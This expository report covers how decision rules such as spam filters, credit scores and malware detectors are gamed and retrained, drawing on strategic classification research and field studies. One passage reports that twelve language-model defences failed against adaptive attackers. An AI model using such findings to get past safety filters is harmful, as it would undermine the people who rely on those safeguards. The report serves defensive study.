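# Adaptive decision systems under gaming, and the race between exploiters and automated patching

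## Decision rules, exploiters and patches

An adaptive decision system is a procedure for sorting cases, such as emails or loan applications, that its owner keeps changing because some people are trying to beat it. For example, spammers find wording that gets past a spam filter, the owner adjusts the filter, and the spammers start looking again. Lenders who score borrowers face the same problem, as do companies that put safety filters on language models, the programs behind chatbots. Software makers face a slightly different version, in which attackers find some of the faults in their programs and the makers send out repairs. This report covers software alongside learned decision models because automated repair is most advanced and best measured in software.

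A decision rule is a fixed procedure that turns observations about a case into a decision. Someone may write it by hand, or a computer may fit it to data. An exploiter is a person, company or program that looks for the rule's weaknesses and uses them. A patch is a change that closes a known weakness.

### Why decision rules rely on proxies

The legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) start *The Algorithm Game* with the choice facing anyone who hands out something scarce. The decision-maker can treat everybody alike, with a lottery or a queue, or distinguish between people by estimating a quality that nobody can observe directly. A lender, for example, estimates whether an applicant will be able to repay. Even qualities that sound physical have to be estimated. Drink-driving law aims to keep impaired drivers off the road, but the police measure alcohol in the breath or blood, which tracks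 impairment closely but not perfectly.

The decision maker works from proxies, measurable features that stand in for the quality it cares about. The owner of a spam filter wants to know whether the recipient wants a message, but has to judge by its words, its links and the past record of the sending address. A credit score stands in for future repayment, and lenders build it from things like payment history and existing debt. A bot detector, such as the one Cloudflare runs for the websites whose traffic it carries, has to tell people from programs by the timing of requests and the details a browser reports about itself. In each case the proxy matches the quality imperfectly, and exploiters take advantage of the mismatch.

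Cofone and Strandburg's *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* splits the gap into layers. In the credit score example, the entries in a borrower's file stand in for what the borrower did, and may be wrong. The formula combines those entries into a prediction, typically of a default or late payment within some fixed period, which may also be wrong. Finally, "late within the period" is a stand-in for what the lender cares about. Cofone and Strandburg argue that a borrower can manipulate the file entries and the prediction but not the lender's choice of what to predict. That seems right for a formula the lender has frozen, but less so for a spam filter that learns from a "report spam" button, because spammers can press the button too.

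Job interviewers also rely on proxies, but an interviewer may notice that every candidate has started wearing a suit and stop giving credit for suits. Cofone and Strandburg point out that an unmodified model, by contrast, always returns the same answer to the same input. An exploiter can therefore keep using a trick that works until the owner changes something.

### Gaming and real improvement

Bambauer and Zarsky define gaming as a deliberate change in behaviour that changes an estimate without changing the quality being estimated. In their example, a wellness programme estimates health from food purchases and fitness tracker readings. A participant who buys carrots without eating them and straps the tracker to a dog is gaming the programme. Taking up exercise also raises the estimate, but it isn't gaming because the participant gets healthier.

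Credit scores are a harder case, and the two pairs of scholars disagree about them. Bambauer and Zarsky count it as gaming when would-be home buyers start using credit cards and paying them off, because in their view this builds a record without making anyone a more responsible debtor. Cofone and Strandburg describe a borrower who learns which factors count, pays her debts on time and keeps her borrowing low relative to her salary. They think she probably does become a safer borrower, and that telling her the factors in effect taught her good financial behaviour.

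The definitions are close enough that the disagreement is about facts. One could compare borrowers with equal scores, some of whom always paid this way and some of whom started after learning that it raises their score. If the late starters default no more often than the others, they improved, and the score is as informative as before. If they default more often, they were gaming. Some cases are clear without data. A borrower who pays a stranger to add them to an old, well-kept card account is gaming, because this adds the stranger's history to their record without changing their own habits.

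"Gaming" is a neutral term here, since fooling a model can lead to a better decision. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of job applicants who change their names on an application to get around a model trained on biased hiring decisions.

Cofone and Strandburg expect less gaming than companies and governments claim when they defend keeping their rules secret. Some features are impossible to change (height) or prohibitively expensive to change (where one lives). Models with many features combine them in complicated ways, so an applicant may have to change several at once, in the right proportions, to shift the result. This argument is persuasive for a person who applies for one loan, but much less so for a spammer, who can send ten thousand variants of a message and see which ones arrive without ever understanding the formula. The money and effort each attempt takes matter as much as the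 complexity of the rule, a point that the formal model of gaming makes exact.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the Lucas critique

Three claims from the 1970s describe what happens to a measure once someone acts on it. They differ in ways that matter later in this report, though people often treat them as one.

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted a measure of the money supply that moved predictably with incomes and interest rates, so that they could use it to guide policy. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, had helped to estimate such a relationship for Britain, and it broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the same thing happened in most developed countries, and that the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had picked.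 He summed this up in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference, which said that an observed statistical regularity "will collapse" when a government tries to use it for control. The version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

Campbell's law, which is about public statistics, comes from Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes. He wrote that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, the more it attracts "corruption pressures" and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a school experiment in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to test items.

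The Lucas critique is an argument rather than an observation like the other two. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the relationships in an economic model result from people's decisions, and that people decide differently when policy changes. A policy change will therefore alter the relationships that the forecaster used to predict its effects.

His inflation example shows the mechanism. Suppose sellers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each of them partly mistakes a general rise for higher demand for their own goods. In simplified form:

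output above trend = b × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

If, for example, b is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation, output is 1% above trend in a year when inflation is 4%. A statistician with data from many years in which people expected 2% will find that each extra point of inflation goes with an extra half point of output. Suppose the government sees this pattern and holds inflation at 4% permanently. People come to expect 4%, the bracket goes to zero, and the extra output disappears. The statistician measured the pattern correctly, but it depended on people expecting 2%, so it didn't predict the effect of the new policy.

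Nobody in that example cheats or tries to look good on a measure. That is the main difference from Campbell's law, which is about people with careers and money at stake. Campbell also adds a second harm, the damage to the schooling or policing itself. Goodhart's law is the loosest of the three. Goodhart offered no mechanism in 1975, and his later encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the law as containing the core of Lucas's point while also covering officials who change their own behaviour so that they can report success. Lucas thought that a pattern would change under a new policy, but not necessarily collapse, and that outsiders could hope to forecast the change if the policy was a rule that everyone understood.

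Goodhart's law does not always hold. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reports that earlier mathematical work found that whether it holds depends on how often extreme values occur in the goal and in the measure's error. Roughly, if huge errors are more common than huge merit, the highest scores will mostly be due to error.

Measures can also fail without an exploiter. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. In the regressional kind, the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so a basketball team that drafts on height alone will get some tall, bad players. In the extremal kind, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks at the extremes. In the causal kind, the proxy may be correlated with the goal without causing it, so changing the proxy does nothing for the goal. Gaming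 is the adversarial kind, where somebody with aims of their own manipulates the proxy. Better statistics can correct for the basketball problem, and the correction keeps working because tall players do not adapt to it.

### The loop

Spammers respond, so the contest is cyclical. The owner deploys a rule. Exploiters probe it by sending variants and watching the results, or by taking a program apart to look for faults, and at some point the owner notices.

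How soon the owner of a decision rule notices that it is being exploited depends on the field. Recipients complain about spam within minutes, but a loan that should never have been made may take a year or more to go bad, and a careful intruder in a computer system may leave no trace that anyone recognises. Exploiters gain without interference until the owner notices, so slow detection can do more harm than a weak rule.

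The owner then makes a patch. Bambauer and Zarsky list the options for an automated decision rule: disclosing less about it, collecting more data, making the model more complex or partly random, changing it frequently, or giving more weight to features that people cannot easily alter. Card companies, for example, hide their fraud-detection methods and modify them often to keep criminals from relying on one method for long.

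Secrecy is the most contested of these moves. Lucas gave nearly the opposite advice, concluding that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". I think the two approaches suit different opponents. Knowing the rule may make someone a better borrower, but it helps a card thief steal. Cofone and Strandburg recommend a middle course that banks and credit bureaus already follow, publishing which features count but not their exact weights.

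The next step is testing. The owner of a learned rule can run the new model on past cases and count its mistakes, but those cases come from people who were responding to the old model. Machine-learning researchers have long worried about new data that differ from the training data, for instance when a lender moves into a new city and meets a different mix of applicants. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes manipulation from that problem. Under manipulation, the meaning of the features changes because the lender has begun to base decisions on them, so the same file now goes with a different chance of repayment. No test on old data will reveal this change in advance.

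Then the owner releases the patch, either to everyone at once or to a small share of systems first, and exploiters study it. A spammer whose messages used to arrive but now bounce can infer roughly what the owner has learned. With software, exploiters can learn far more precisely what changed, because anyone with both the old and new versions can compare them. They then start probing again, this time against the patched rule.

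### Repaired code and retrained models

Calling a retrained model a "patch" extends a software term. Retraining means fitting a model again on newer data, including data from people who were reacting to the old model. The term fits because retraining plays the same role as a code repair. After somebody finds a weakness, the owner changes the system to close it. The change needs testing, may break something that worked, and reveals information when it is released.

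Economic forecasters were patching their models before spam filters existed. Lucas observed that they kept refitting their equations, ignored most data from before 1947, and adjusted their models whenever recent forecasts had missed in one direction. The underlying relationships drifted, although in theory they were fixed and more data should have made the estimates more precise. Lucas suspected that part of the drift was people adapting. He did not blame the forecasters, whose short-term predictions were good, but he objected that this success was no evidence of how the economy would behave under a different policy. Likewise, a filter that its owner retrains every night can be accurate today, but that accuracy may be no evidence of how it will perform next month.

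Code and models differ in how long a patch lasts. Suppose a program sets aside room for 256 characters and copies in whatever arrives. An attacker sends 300, and the extra characters overwrite neighbouring memory. If the programmer adds a length check, no message can trigger that fault in that place again. This is a root-cause fix, and it is possible because the programmer can state what the program should do for every input and then make it do that.

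Nobody can define an unwanted email in the same way, and a spammer can write any text an honest sender can. Retraining the filter makes the old tricks useless and the next trick harder, perhaps hard enough that many spammers give up, but the gap between proxy and quality remains. The change is also harder to inspect than a three-line length check, which a reviewer can read. A retrained model may differ from its predecessor in millions of numbers and may now get cases wrong that nobody had complained about, so the reviewer has to check samples instead.

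The contrast has exceptions in both directions. Many software patches don't fix the root cause. A software maker in a hurry may block only the particular message that attackers were sending, and the attackers then change a few characters and carry on, as spammers do. And some proxies hold up well, namely those that are easy for deserving people to show and hard for anyone else. Cofone and Strandburg cite Canadian mortgage lending, where they see no gaming even though banks are open about their criteria (income, employment, liquid assets). That depends on the bank confirming the income with someone other than the applicant, because self-reported income is about as easy to fake as the wording of an email.

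## Why a fixed decision rule gets gamed

People game a rule when a better decision is worth more to them than the money or effort needed to change what the rule measures. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this comparison mathematically, and much of the later theory builds on it. Its opening example is a school that admits children partly by how many books their parents own, because that number predicts success in class. Books are cheap, so parents who hear about the rule can buy many that nobody will read.

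### The strategic classification model

The model has two players. Jury, the decision maker, publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features. Contestant, who stands for everyone facing the rule, can then change those features before Jury applies it. A cost function c(x, y) gives the price of going from features x to features y. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so a person who starts with features x picks the y that maximises

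decision at y − c(x, y)

This choice is the person's best response. Going from rejection to acceptance gains 2 units, so someone facing rejection changes their features only if reaching an accepted set takes less than 2 units. They then choose the accepted set that takes the least to reach. Everyone else keeps their current features.

Jury's goal is for its decisions on the changed features to match the right decisions on the original ones as often as possible. This assumes that changing features never makes a person more deserving, so the model leaves out cases like a borrower who becomes safer by learning to pay on time.

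Economists call this a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game. The leader commits to a move, and the follower sees it and responds. As the leader, Jury can work out people's best response to each rule it might publish and choose the rule that does best after they respond. Ordinary machine learning picks the rule that does best on people who have not yet reacted to it.

The order of moves also matters when owners test a defence. If they test a filter against a fixed list of known attacks, the attacker has moved first, and the filter may look stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) found that none of 12 language-model defences withstood attackers who adapted to them, although all had looked strong against fixed tests.

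### A lender with a pass mark of 600

Suppose a lender wants to lend to people whose credit score would be 600 or more without any effort to raise it, and announces 600 as the pass mark. The loan is worth $500 to an applicant and each extra point costs $10 in fees or effort, so nobody will pay for more than 50 points. An applicant at 580 spends $200 to gain 20 points and ends up $300 better off. An applicant at 540 would have to spend $600, so doesn't try. An applicant at 550 breaks even, and if we assume that people who break even go ahead, everyone who starts at 550 or above gets a loan. The lender sees many applicants at exactly 600 and cannot tell which of them started there and which raised their scores.

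A lender that anticipates this will announce a cutoff of 650 instead. An applicant at 600 can reach it by spending $500, which is what the loan is worth to them, but one at 599 would have to spend $510, so the lender ends up with exactly the borrowers it wanted.

The higher mark works only if the lender sticks to it. Applicants who started between 600 and 650, all good borrowers, now raise their scores to 650, so the lender sees no scores in between. It would conclude from this that it could cut the mark to 610 without admitting any bad risks, but then everyone who started at 560 or above would pass. The lender also has to know how much applicants spend to gain a point. At $5 a point, a mark of 650 lets in everyone who started at 550 or above, and at $20 it shuts out good borrowers who started below 625.

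Real rules combine many features, but for one broad class of costs that complexity gives no protection once the rule is public. Hardt and colleagues call a cost separable if each set of features has its own price and moving to a more expensive set costs the difference. For example, a family that owns 50 books and wants 100 pays only for the other 50. A lender might accept a thousand different combinations of features, but applicants will aim for the cheapest, so the rule works like a single pass mark measured in money. Hardt and colleagues proved that Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule from labelled examples when costs are separable. They also proved that for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

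They also tried the method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Gaming the filter costs a spammer revenue, because a message without its malware link gets through but earns nothing. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming, and even when they deliberately used somewhat inaccurate costs.

### What honest applicants pay

With the cutoff at 650, undeserving applicants don't spend anything to raise their scores, because doing so would cost them more than the loan is worth to them. The only people who spend money are good borrowers, whom the lender wanted to approve from the start. Someone at 610 spends $400 to qualify for a loan they would have gotten without spending anything if nobody could game the score. If good borrowers' scores are spread evenly between 600 and 650, they spend $250 each on average.

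Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. They define it as the minimum cost of getting accepted, averaged over everyone who deserves acceptance. They prove that, for a wide class of cost functions, any rule that is more accurate after gaming than the naive rule also has a higher social burden. The example shows why, since the lender gains accuracy only by raising the mark, and honest people must then do more to reach it.

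The lender could set the cutoff at 625 instead of 650, which would admit everyone from 575 up and cost good borrowers at most $250. Milli and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for an aid agency sorting disaster victims. People in real need may find it very hard to change their features, but any help given to people who gamed the rule leaves less for others.

The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose some applicants pay $15 a point because they have less time or worse advice. They can afford only 33 points, so with the mark at 650, good borrowers in this group who start between 600 and 616 go without a loan. Milli and colleagues proved that raising the mark widens the gap in burden between two groups if one group pays more per point. Under a mild condition on costs, the gap also widens if one group's deserving members start with lower scores. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores,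 black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Milli and colleagues assumed a cost per point rather than measuring it, so the data support the direction of the effect but not its size.

### A field experiment in Kenya

The lender in the example knew what a point costs, but real lenders usually don't. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018) measured such costs in Nairobi and built a rule that accounts for them. Kenya suited the experiment because lenders there score applicants by how they use their phones, and about 27% of adults had such a loan outstanding at the time.

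The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners, who kept an app on their phones for about 16 weeks. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as calls, texts, location and battery level. Financial regulations prevented the team from making real loans, so the app paid cash instead. Every Wednesday participants could open a new "challenge", and a week later they received their winnings by mobile money, plus 100 shillings for uploading their data.

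In the early weeks the challenges served to collect training data. Some paid a flat sum whatever people did, which showed how they normally used their phones. Others paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings for every incoming call up to a limit of 250. By comparing the two, the researchers could estimate how far each behaviour moves per cent of reward. They assumed that the cost of a change grows with its square:

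cost = ½ × k × (change)²

A person who earns b cents per action then changes their behaviour by b / k. For texts sent, k was about 0.035, so a reward of one cent per text produces roughly 29 extra texts a week. For outgoing calls, k was 0.48, so the same reward produces about two extra calls. Incoming calls and texts were harder to change than outgoing ones because someone else has to initiate them.

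An ordinary model chooses the weights that best predict income from phone use as recorded. To train the manipulation-resistant rule, the researchers calculated how every person would change their phone use if a candidate set of weights determined the payment, then measured the error, and repeated this for each candidate set. The resulting rule fits the original data less well but fits better after people have reacted.

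Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming about twice as easy as those at the 10th, so the owner can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from everyone, as the lender does by adding 50 points to the pass mark. A large number of calls reflects partly income and partly skill at gaming, so the robust rule usually puts less weight on behaviours that are easy to change. The ordinary rule for spotting high earners added 0.63 cents per outgoing call, deducted 0.40 cents per text sent and added 0.07 cents per text received. The robust rule still added 0.54 cents per outgoing call, but it cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.11 cents and replaced texts received with a small deduction for texts in the evening.

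In the final weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone it classified as belonging to a target group, such as high earners. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the ordinary or the robust rule. They told some participants only the target, and also showed others the rule's weights and an earnings calculator. The table gives the root mean squared error, which measures the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them.

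| Target and disclosure | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Income, weights hidden | $3.55 | $3.53 |
| Income, weights shown | $3.68 | $3.48 |
| Income and intelligence averaged, weights hidden | $4.22 | $4.22 |
| Income and intelligence averaged, weights shown | $4.36 | $4.19 |

The ordinary and robust rules did about equally well when the weights were hidden. When the weights were shown, the robust rule's error was 5% lower than the ordinary rule's for income, and 12% lower across all the targets in the experiment. Showing the weights made the ordinary rule 17% worse and the robust rule 6% worse across all targets.

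These gains are modest, and some of the evidence for them is thin. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so both rules made errors about as large as the average payment. The income comparison in which participants saw the weights rests on 90 person-weeks for the ordinary rule and 74 for the robust one. Participants who saw the ordinary rule's weights made about 14 more calls a week, an estimate only just distinguishable from zero. The measurements of how easily people can change each behavior are firmer. The number of texts sent responded to payment 49 times as strongly as the number of people called during working hours, a difference that data on ordinary phone use alone would not reveal.

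Dropping the features that people can easily change instead did worse in the researchers' simulations, because it also threw away useful information. Guessing the costs may work as a shortcut. The team asked 171 people, from economists to online gig workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. Their guesses were generally too low and correlated only loosely (0.30) with the measured costs, yet a rule trained on them did substantially better in simulation for one of the two targets and about the same for the other.

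### How a secret rule leaks

Most companies keep their decision rule secret and retrain it when it starts to fail. Hardt and colleagues object that secrecy is "not a robust solution", partly because outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions.

The simplest fixed rule is a pass mark. Suppose the mark is one of 1,024 possible values and an exploiter can submit any score they like. If they submit the middle value, the result shows whether the mark is above it, which leaves 512 candidates. Each further submission halves the number again, so ten are enough to find the mark. A rule that adds up six weighted features takes only about sixty submissions, because about ten locate one point on the boundary between acceptance and rejection, and six suitable points determine the boundary.

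Loan applicants can't pick their scores or apply sixty times, but they can share their results. If a hundred applicants with scores spread evenly over the same 1,024 values do so, the gap between the highest rejected score and the lowest accepted one will average about 20 points. In Germany, a campaign asked the public to donate their credit records so that it could reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who traded tips in private chat groups on gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

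A determined exploiter can work out a decision rule alone. Björkegren and colleagues recount a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who studied a digital lender's approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. Once he understood the rule, he took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

### The dispute over secrecy

Secrecy is still useful even though rules leak, because an exploiter who needs months to work out a rule does less damage than one who can read it on a website. The legal scholars who disagree about disclosure are arguing about how much that delay helps and whom it helps.

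Bambauer and Zarsky treat secrecy as one countermove in a longer game, and want the law to judge each move by its effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal autonomy. They distinguish four ways to game a rule. People can avoid it, as drivers do when they learn where police have set up a checkpoint. They can also alter their conduct, falsify the input, or obfuscate by flooding the system with false alarms.

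Cofone and Strandburg went through the same list and found that disclosing the rule seldom makes the last two tactics, lying and obfuscation, easier. Anyone filling in a form can already guess that the answers count, so publishing the rule adds little temptation to lie, and a lender can check the answers with an employer or a bank. Obfuscation is expensive because it takes many people. A smuggling ring, for example, would have to send out crowds of innocent travellers who fit the suspicious profile to try to overwhelm the police with searches.

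That leaves altered conduct, in which they include avoidance. Even there, disclosing the rule may not help people game it much. Suppose smugglers learn that buying a ticket with cash at the last minute attracts attention. They could book two weeks ahead by card, but if they buy late and in cash because their business requires it, switching would hurt that business. People also have less incentive to game a rule they only partly understand. An applicant who could spend $200 to win a $500 loan, but thinks this has only a 30% chance of working, won't bother because the expected return is only $150.

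Cofone and Strandburg also distrust the owners' motives. A company that warns of gaming may want to hide a biased rule or avoid paying for better proxies. This is a good reason to make owners explain who would game the rule and how, but a weaker reason to expect little gaming, because a company with something to hide may face real exploiters too.

Some theorists even argue that secrecy can make the owner's decisions worse. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender that anticipates gaming when it sets its rule, like the one with the mark at 650, but keeps the rule secret. Applicants estimate the rule from decisions they have seen and respond to their estimate. The "price of opacity" is the lender's error rate when the rule is secret minus its error rate when applicants know it.

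Small misjudgements can have large effects. Suppose the secret mark is 650 but applicants believe it is 640. Everyone from 590 to 640 pays to reach 640, and everyone between 640 and 650 does nothing because they think they already qualify. All of them fail, so an error of only ten points makes the lender turn away every good borrower who started below 650. The harm is smaller if applicants believe the mark is 660. Those between 600 and 610 give up because reaching 660 looks too expensive, and the rest overpay but get their loans.

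Ghalme and colleagues ran a simulation with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a US peer-to-peer lending site. When applicants had seen few decisions, keeping the decision rule secret added about 9 percentage points to the error rate, and roughly half of the good borrowers who would have got loans under a public rule were denied them. Secrecy still added about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions. Poorly connected applicants did worst. One simulated borrower qualified on her real features, but nearly everyone she knew had been turned down, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and lost the loan.

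In the main version of these simulations, applicants treat their estimate as exact, whereas a cautious person would aim above it. The price of opacity can also be negative, because some people the lender doesn't want will misjudge the rule too. The comparison covers only lenders that have already raised the pass mark. There is no such price when a lender hides a pass mark of 600 from people who then do nothing.

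Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) studied decision makers who update their rule as people arrive one at a time, in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* In their model, people who can't see the current rule respond to a weighted average of past ones, like students who go by earlier years' admission cutoffs. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how long they remember old rules. Shao, Xie and Yang proved that hiding the current rule can multiply the decision maker's worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), or ten when γ is 0.9. In other cases, the multiplier is the largest number of different starting points from which people can end up looking the same.

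Both multipliers have an intuitive explanation. If people have long memories, they keep responding to old rules well after the decision maker has changed them. Under a public rule, people who cannot pass leave their features unchanged, so the decision maker sees their true features and can learn from them. People with outdated beliefs change their features anyway, which hides the original values.

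The theorem concerns the worst case and assumes that people know every past rule exactly and lack only the current one, so it does not show that secrecy usually backfires. That assumption fits college cutoffs better than spam filters. The Kenyan experiment is better evidence of how much secrecy helps in practice, because real people chose how to respond. Björkegren and colleagues estimated the loss from replacing a secret ordinary rule with a published robust one at less than 8%, and found no loss for income and intelligence. But participants had only a week per challenge and a few dollars at stake, so a lender facing professional fraudsters would probably lose more by publishing.

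### When a fixed rule is safe

A fixed rule holds up if people who don't deserve a good decision can't profit by cheating to get one. A small gain can be enough to deter them, but the gain includes every later use of the trick. Suppose finding a wording that gets past a spam filter takes $200 of work, and each delivered message earns a tenth of a cent. Nobody would do that work to send one message, but a spammer who delivers more than 200,000 makes a profit.

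Features that are hard to manipulate give better protection, provided the system's owner has checked how hard they are to change. A feature's predictive power doesn't show this. In the Kenyan data, a phone's average battery level was among the best predictors and also among the easiest to manipulate. The average length of a person's calls, however, hardly changed when people were paid to change it.

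A rule can also be safe because its features cause the quality its owner cares about, so people who work on their score improve that quality too. But limiting a rule to such features can make it less accurate, and it works only if faking a feature is harder than improving it. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) note in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* that people facing a single test take the easier route, and that no choice of pass mark alone will change this.

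A series of tests can favor honest effort even when a single test favors faking, because real improvement lasts and faking has to start again each time. Suppose a point costs $10 to earn and $6 to fake, and a fifth of earned points fade before the next test. For one test that requires 50 extra points, faking costs $300 and earning them costs $500. Over five such tests, faking costs $1,500. Earning the points costs only $900, which is $500 at first and $100 before each of the four later tests to replace the ten points that faded. Huang and colleagues showed that levels of gradually rising difficulty can make honest effort the better long-run choice even when faking is easier at each level. If the levels are badly chosen, completely unqualified people can reach the top by faking.

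## How retraining responds to gaming, and when it settles

Owners of learned decision rules usually respond to gaming by retraining. How well retraining works depends mainly on how soon they find out which decisions were wrong and how strongly people react to each new version.

### The retraining cycle

In each round, the owner gathers recent cases, finds out how they turned out, checks whether the data have shifted, refits the model and deploys the new version. Engineers call a shift in the data over time "concept drift". Gaming is one cause, but a recession or a new phone model can also shift the data.

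One way to detect drift is to track the model's error rate and raise an alarm when it rises by more than chance would explain, but this requires true outcomes. The alternative is to compare recent inputs with older ones, such as this month's loan applications with last year's. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that without outcomes, the only detectable drift is a change in the inputs. This check misses any gaming that leaves the overall mix of applications unchanged. It also raises false alarms, because in a large dataset even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Eck and colleagues, whose 2022 work the paper cites, ran such tests on supply-chain models in commercial use and found a highly significant shift every time, though none mattered in practice.

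The owner then has to decide whether to act. *When to Retrain* (2026) describes a fraud model whose error rate rises five per cent in an afternoon. The team could retrain immediately, wait for stronger evidence or wait for next week's scheduled retraining. Most teams follow a rule of thumb, such as retraining every night, partly because there is little evidence about when a more sophisticated method would do better. Retraining takes time, and the old model keeps making decisions until the new one is live. Large payment processors lengthen the wait by first running the new model alongside the old one without acting on its output.

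### Late and missing outcomes

A bank learns that a card payment was fraudulent when the cardholder notices and disputes it, typically 30 to 180 days later. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before judging a fraud model's results. Loans can take years to go bad. For malicious software, the bottleneck is expert labour. *DRMD* (2025) cites older estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's app store, while an average company can examine about 80 a day by hand, so 10,000 apps would take it about four months.

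A lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so its measured error rate covers only the people it approved. If a retrained model starts rejecting honest borrowers who resemble gamers, the lender's records won't show those mistakes. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this problem from outcomes that are only late. The measured error rate is merely out of date if the delay is unrelated to both the model's decision and the outcome. But if the decision determines which outcomes the system's owner sees, the error rate is biased, and waiting longer won't correct it.

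The owner can correct the bias by obtaining outcomes for a random sample. Suppose a lender's model would reject 10,000 applicants, and the lender approves 100 of them at random. If 60 repay, then roughly 6,000 of the 10,000 rejections would be mistakes. The lender loses money on the other 40 loans. A cheaper method estimates a model's accuracy from the probabilities it predicts. If the model gives each of 100 payments a 2% chance of fraud, the owner expects two frauds. This method requires accurate probabilities, so it stops working when gaming distorts them.

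Getting outcomes sooner usually helps, but not always. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework* reports that Parreira and Prati tested seven delays on eleven datasets and found that measured performance fell as the delay grew. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) found the same on one group of data streams. On another, a benchmark of insect sensor recordings, removing the delay made the retraining system perform much worse. This may be because a system with instant feedback also reacts to noise.

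### How often to refit

Suppose exploiters need 3 days to find a workaround for each new version of a rule, and each refit closes the workaround they found. If the owner refits every 10 days, exploiters have a working one for 7 of those days. If the owner refits every 4 days, they have one for 1 day in 4. If the owner refits every 3 days, they never get to use one.

If outcomes take 30 days to arrive, the trick still first works on day 3, but the owner doesn't learn of any bad decisions until day 33. Refits before then use data in which the trick does not show up as a problem, so they leave the gap open. An owner who refits every 4 days closes it on day 36, and one who refits every 10 days closes it on day 40.

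| Owner refits every | Outcomes arrive | Exploiters have a working trick for |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | at once | 7 of 10 days (70%) |
| 4 days | at once | 1 of 4 days (25%) |
| 10 days | after 30 days | 37 of 40 days (93%) |
| 4 days | after 30 days | 33 of 36 days (92%) |

When outcomes arrive late, refitting more often makes almost no difference. The owner gains more by learning the outcomes sooner. If investigators check a sample of payments within 5 days, an owner who refits every 4 days blocks the trick on day 8, and the share of time that exploiters have a working trick falls to 5 days in 8. Slowing the exploiters down also helps, though less. If they need 10 days instead of 3 to find a trick, and outcomes still take 30, they have a working one for 30 days in every 40.

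These figures are optimistic because the refit may close only part of the gap, and the exploiters may have a second trick ready when the first one fails.

### How quickly real detectors decay

Security companies can often get outcomes within a day. In *MANTIS*, Deniz, Nabeel and colleagues (2025) describe a detector that finds about 19,000 newly created malicious web domains a day and had been running for over a year. They retrain it daily, and on that schedule its precision, the share of flagged domains that really are malicious, was 99.7%, and it caught 86.9% of malicious domains. When they left a trained model alone, its precision declined noticeably after 14 days, so they advise retraining at least every two weeks. The outcomes arrive so fast because they come from VirusTotal, which pools the verdicts of more than 90 security scanners, but this also means that a malicious domain that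 fools all the scanners does not count as a miss.

Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, measured decay over longer periods by collecting 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, training detectors on earlier years and testing them on later ones. They report F1, a score that combines precision with the share of malware caught and reaches 100 for a perfect detector. LightGBM, a standard model, used each app's code and requested permissions. It scored 91.6 on apps from the same period as its training data, 40.3 on apps from soon after that period and 35.7 on later ones.

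The old models were more useful than those scores suggest. Given one malicious and one harmless app from long after the training period, the same detector still ranked the malicious one as more suspicious about 84% of the time, down from 98%. Part of the fall in F1 may come from a cutoff that no longer suits the data, or from a change in how common malware is, and an owner might recover some of the loss just by moving the cutoff. The results also varied enormously from year to year.

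The decline is also uneven. *LAMDA* (2025), an earlier collection covering 12 years of Android apps, shows a sharp drop in F1 between 2016 and 2017 and a partial rise for apps from 2019 to 2022. A company that retrained every January would have done so too late in some years and with little benefit in others.

Retraining restores accuracy, but the gain can be brief when opponents adapt. *DRIFT* (2026) used data from 2017 to 2025 to test detectors of the throwaway domain names that malware generates to contact its controllers. Models trained on 2023 data started with low error rates but degraded rapidly on data from one or two years later. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) followed a classifier that nobody was trying to beat, using questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Its accuracy declined gradually without retraining and jumped back up after each quarterly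 retraining.

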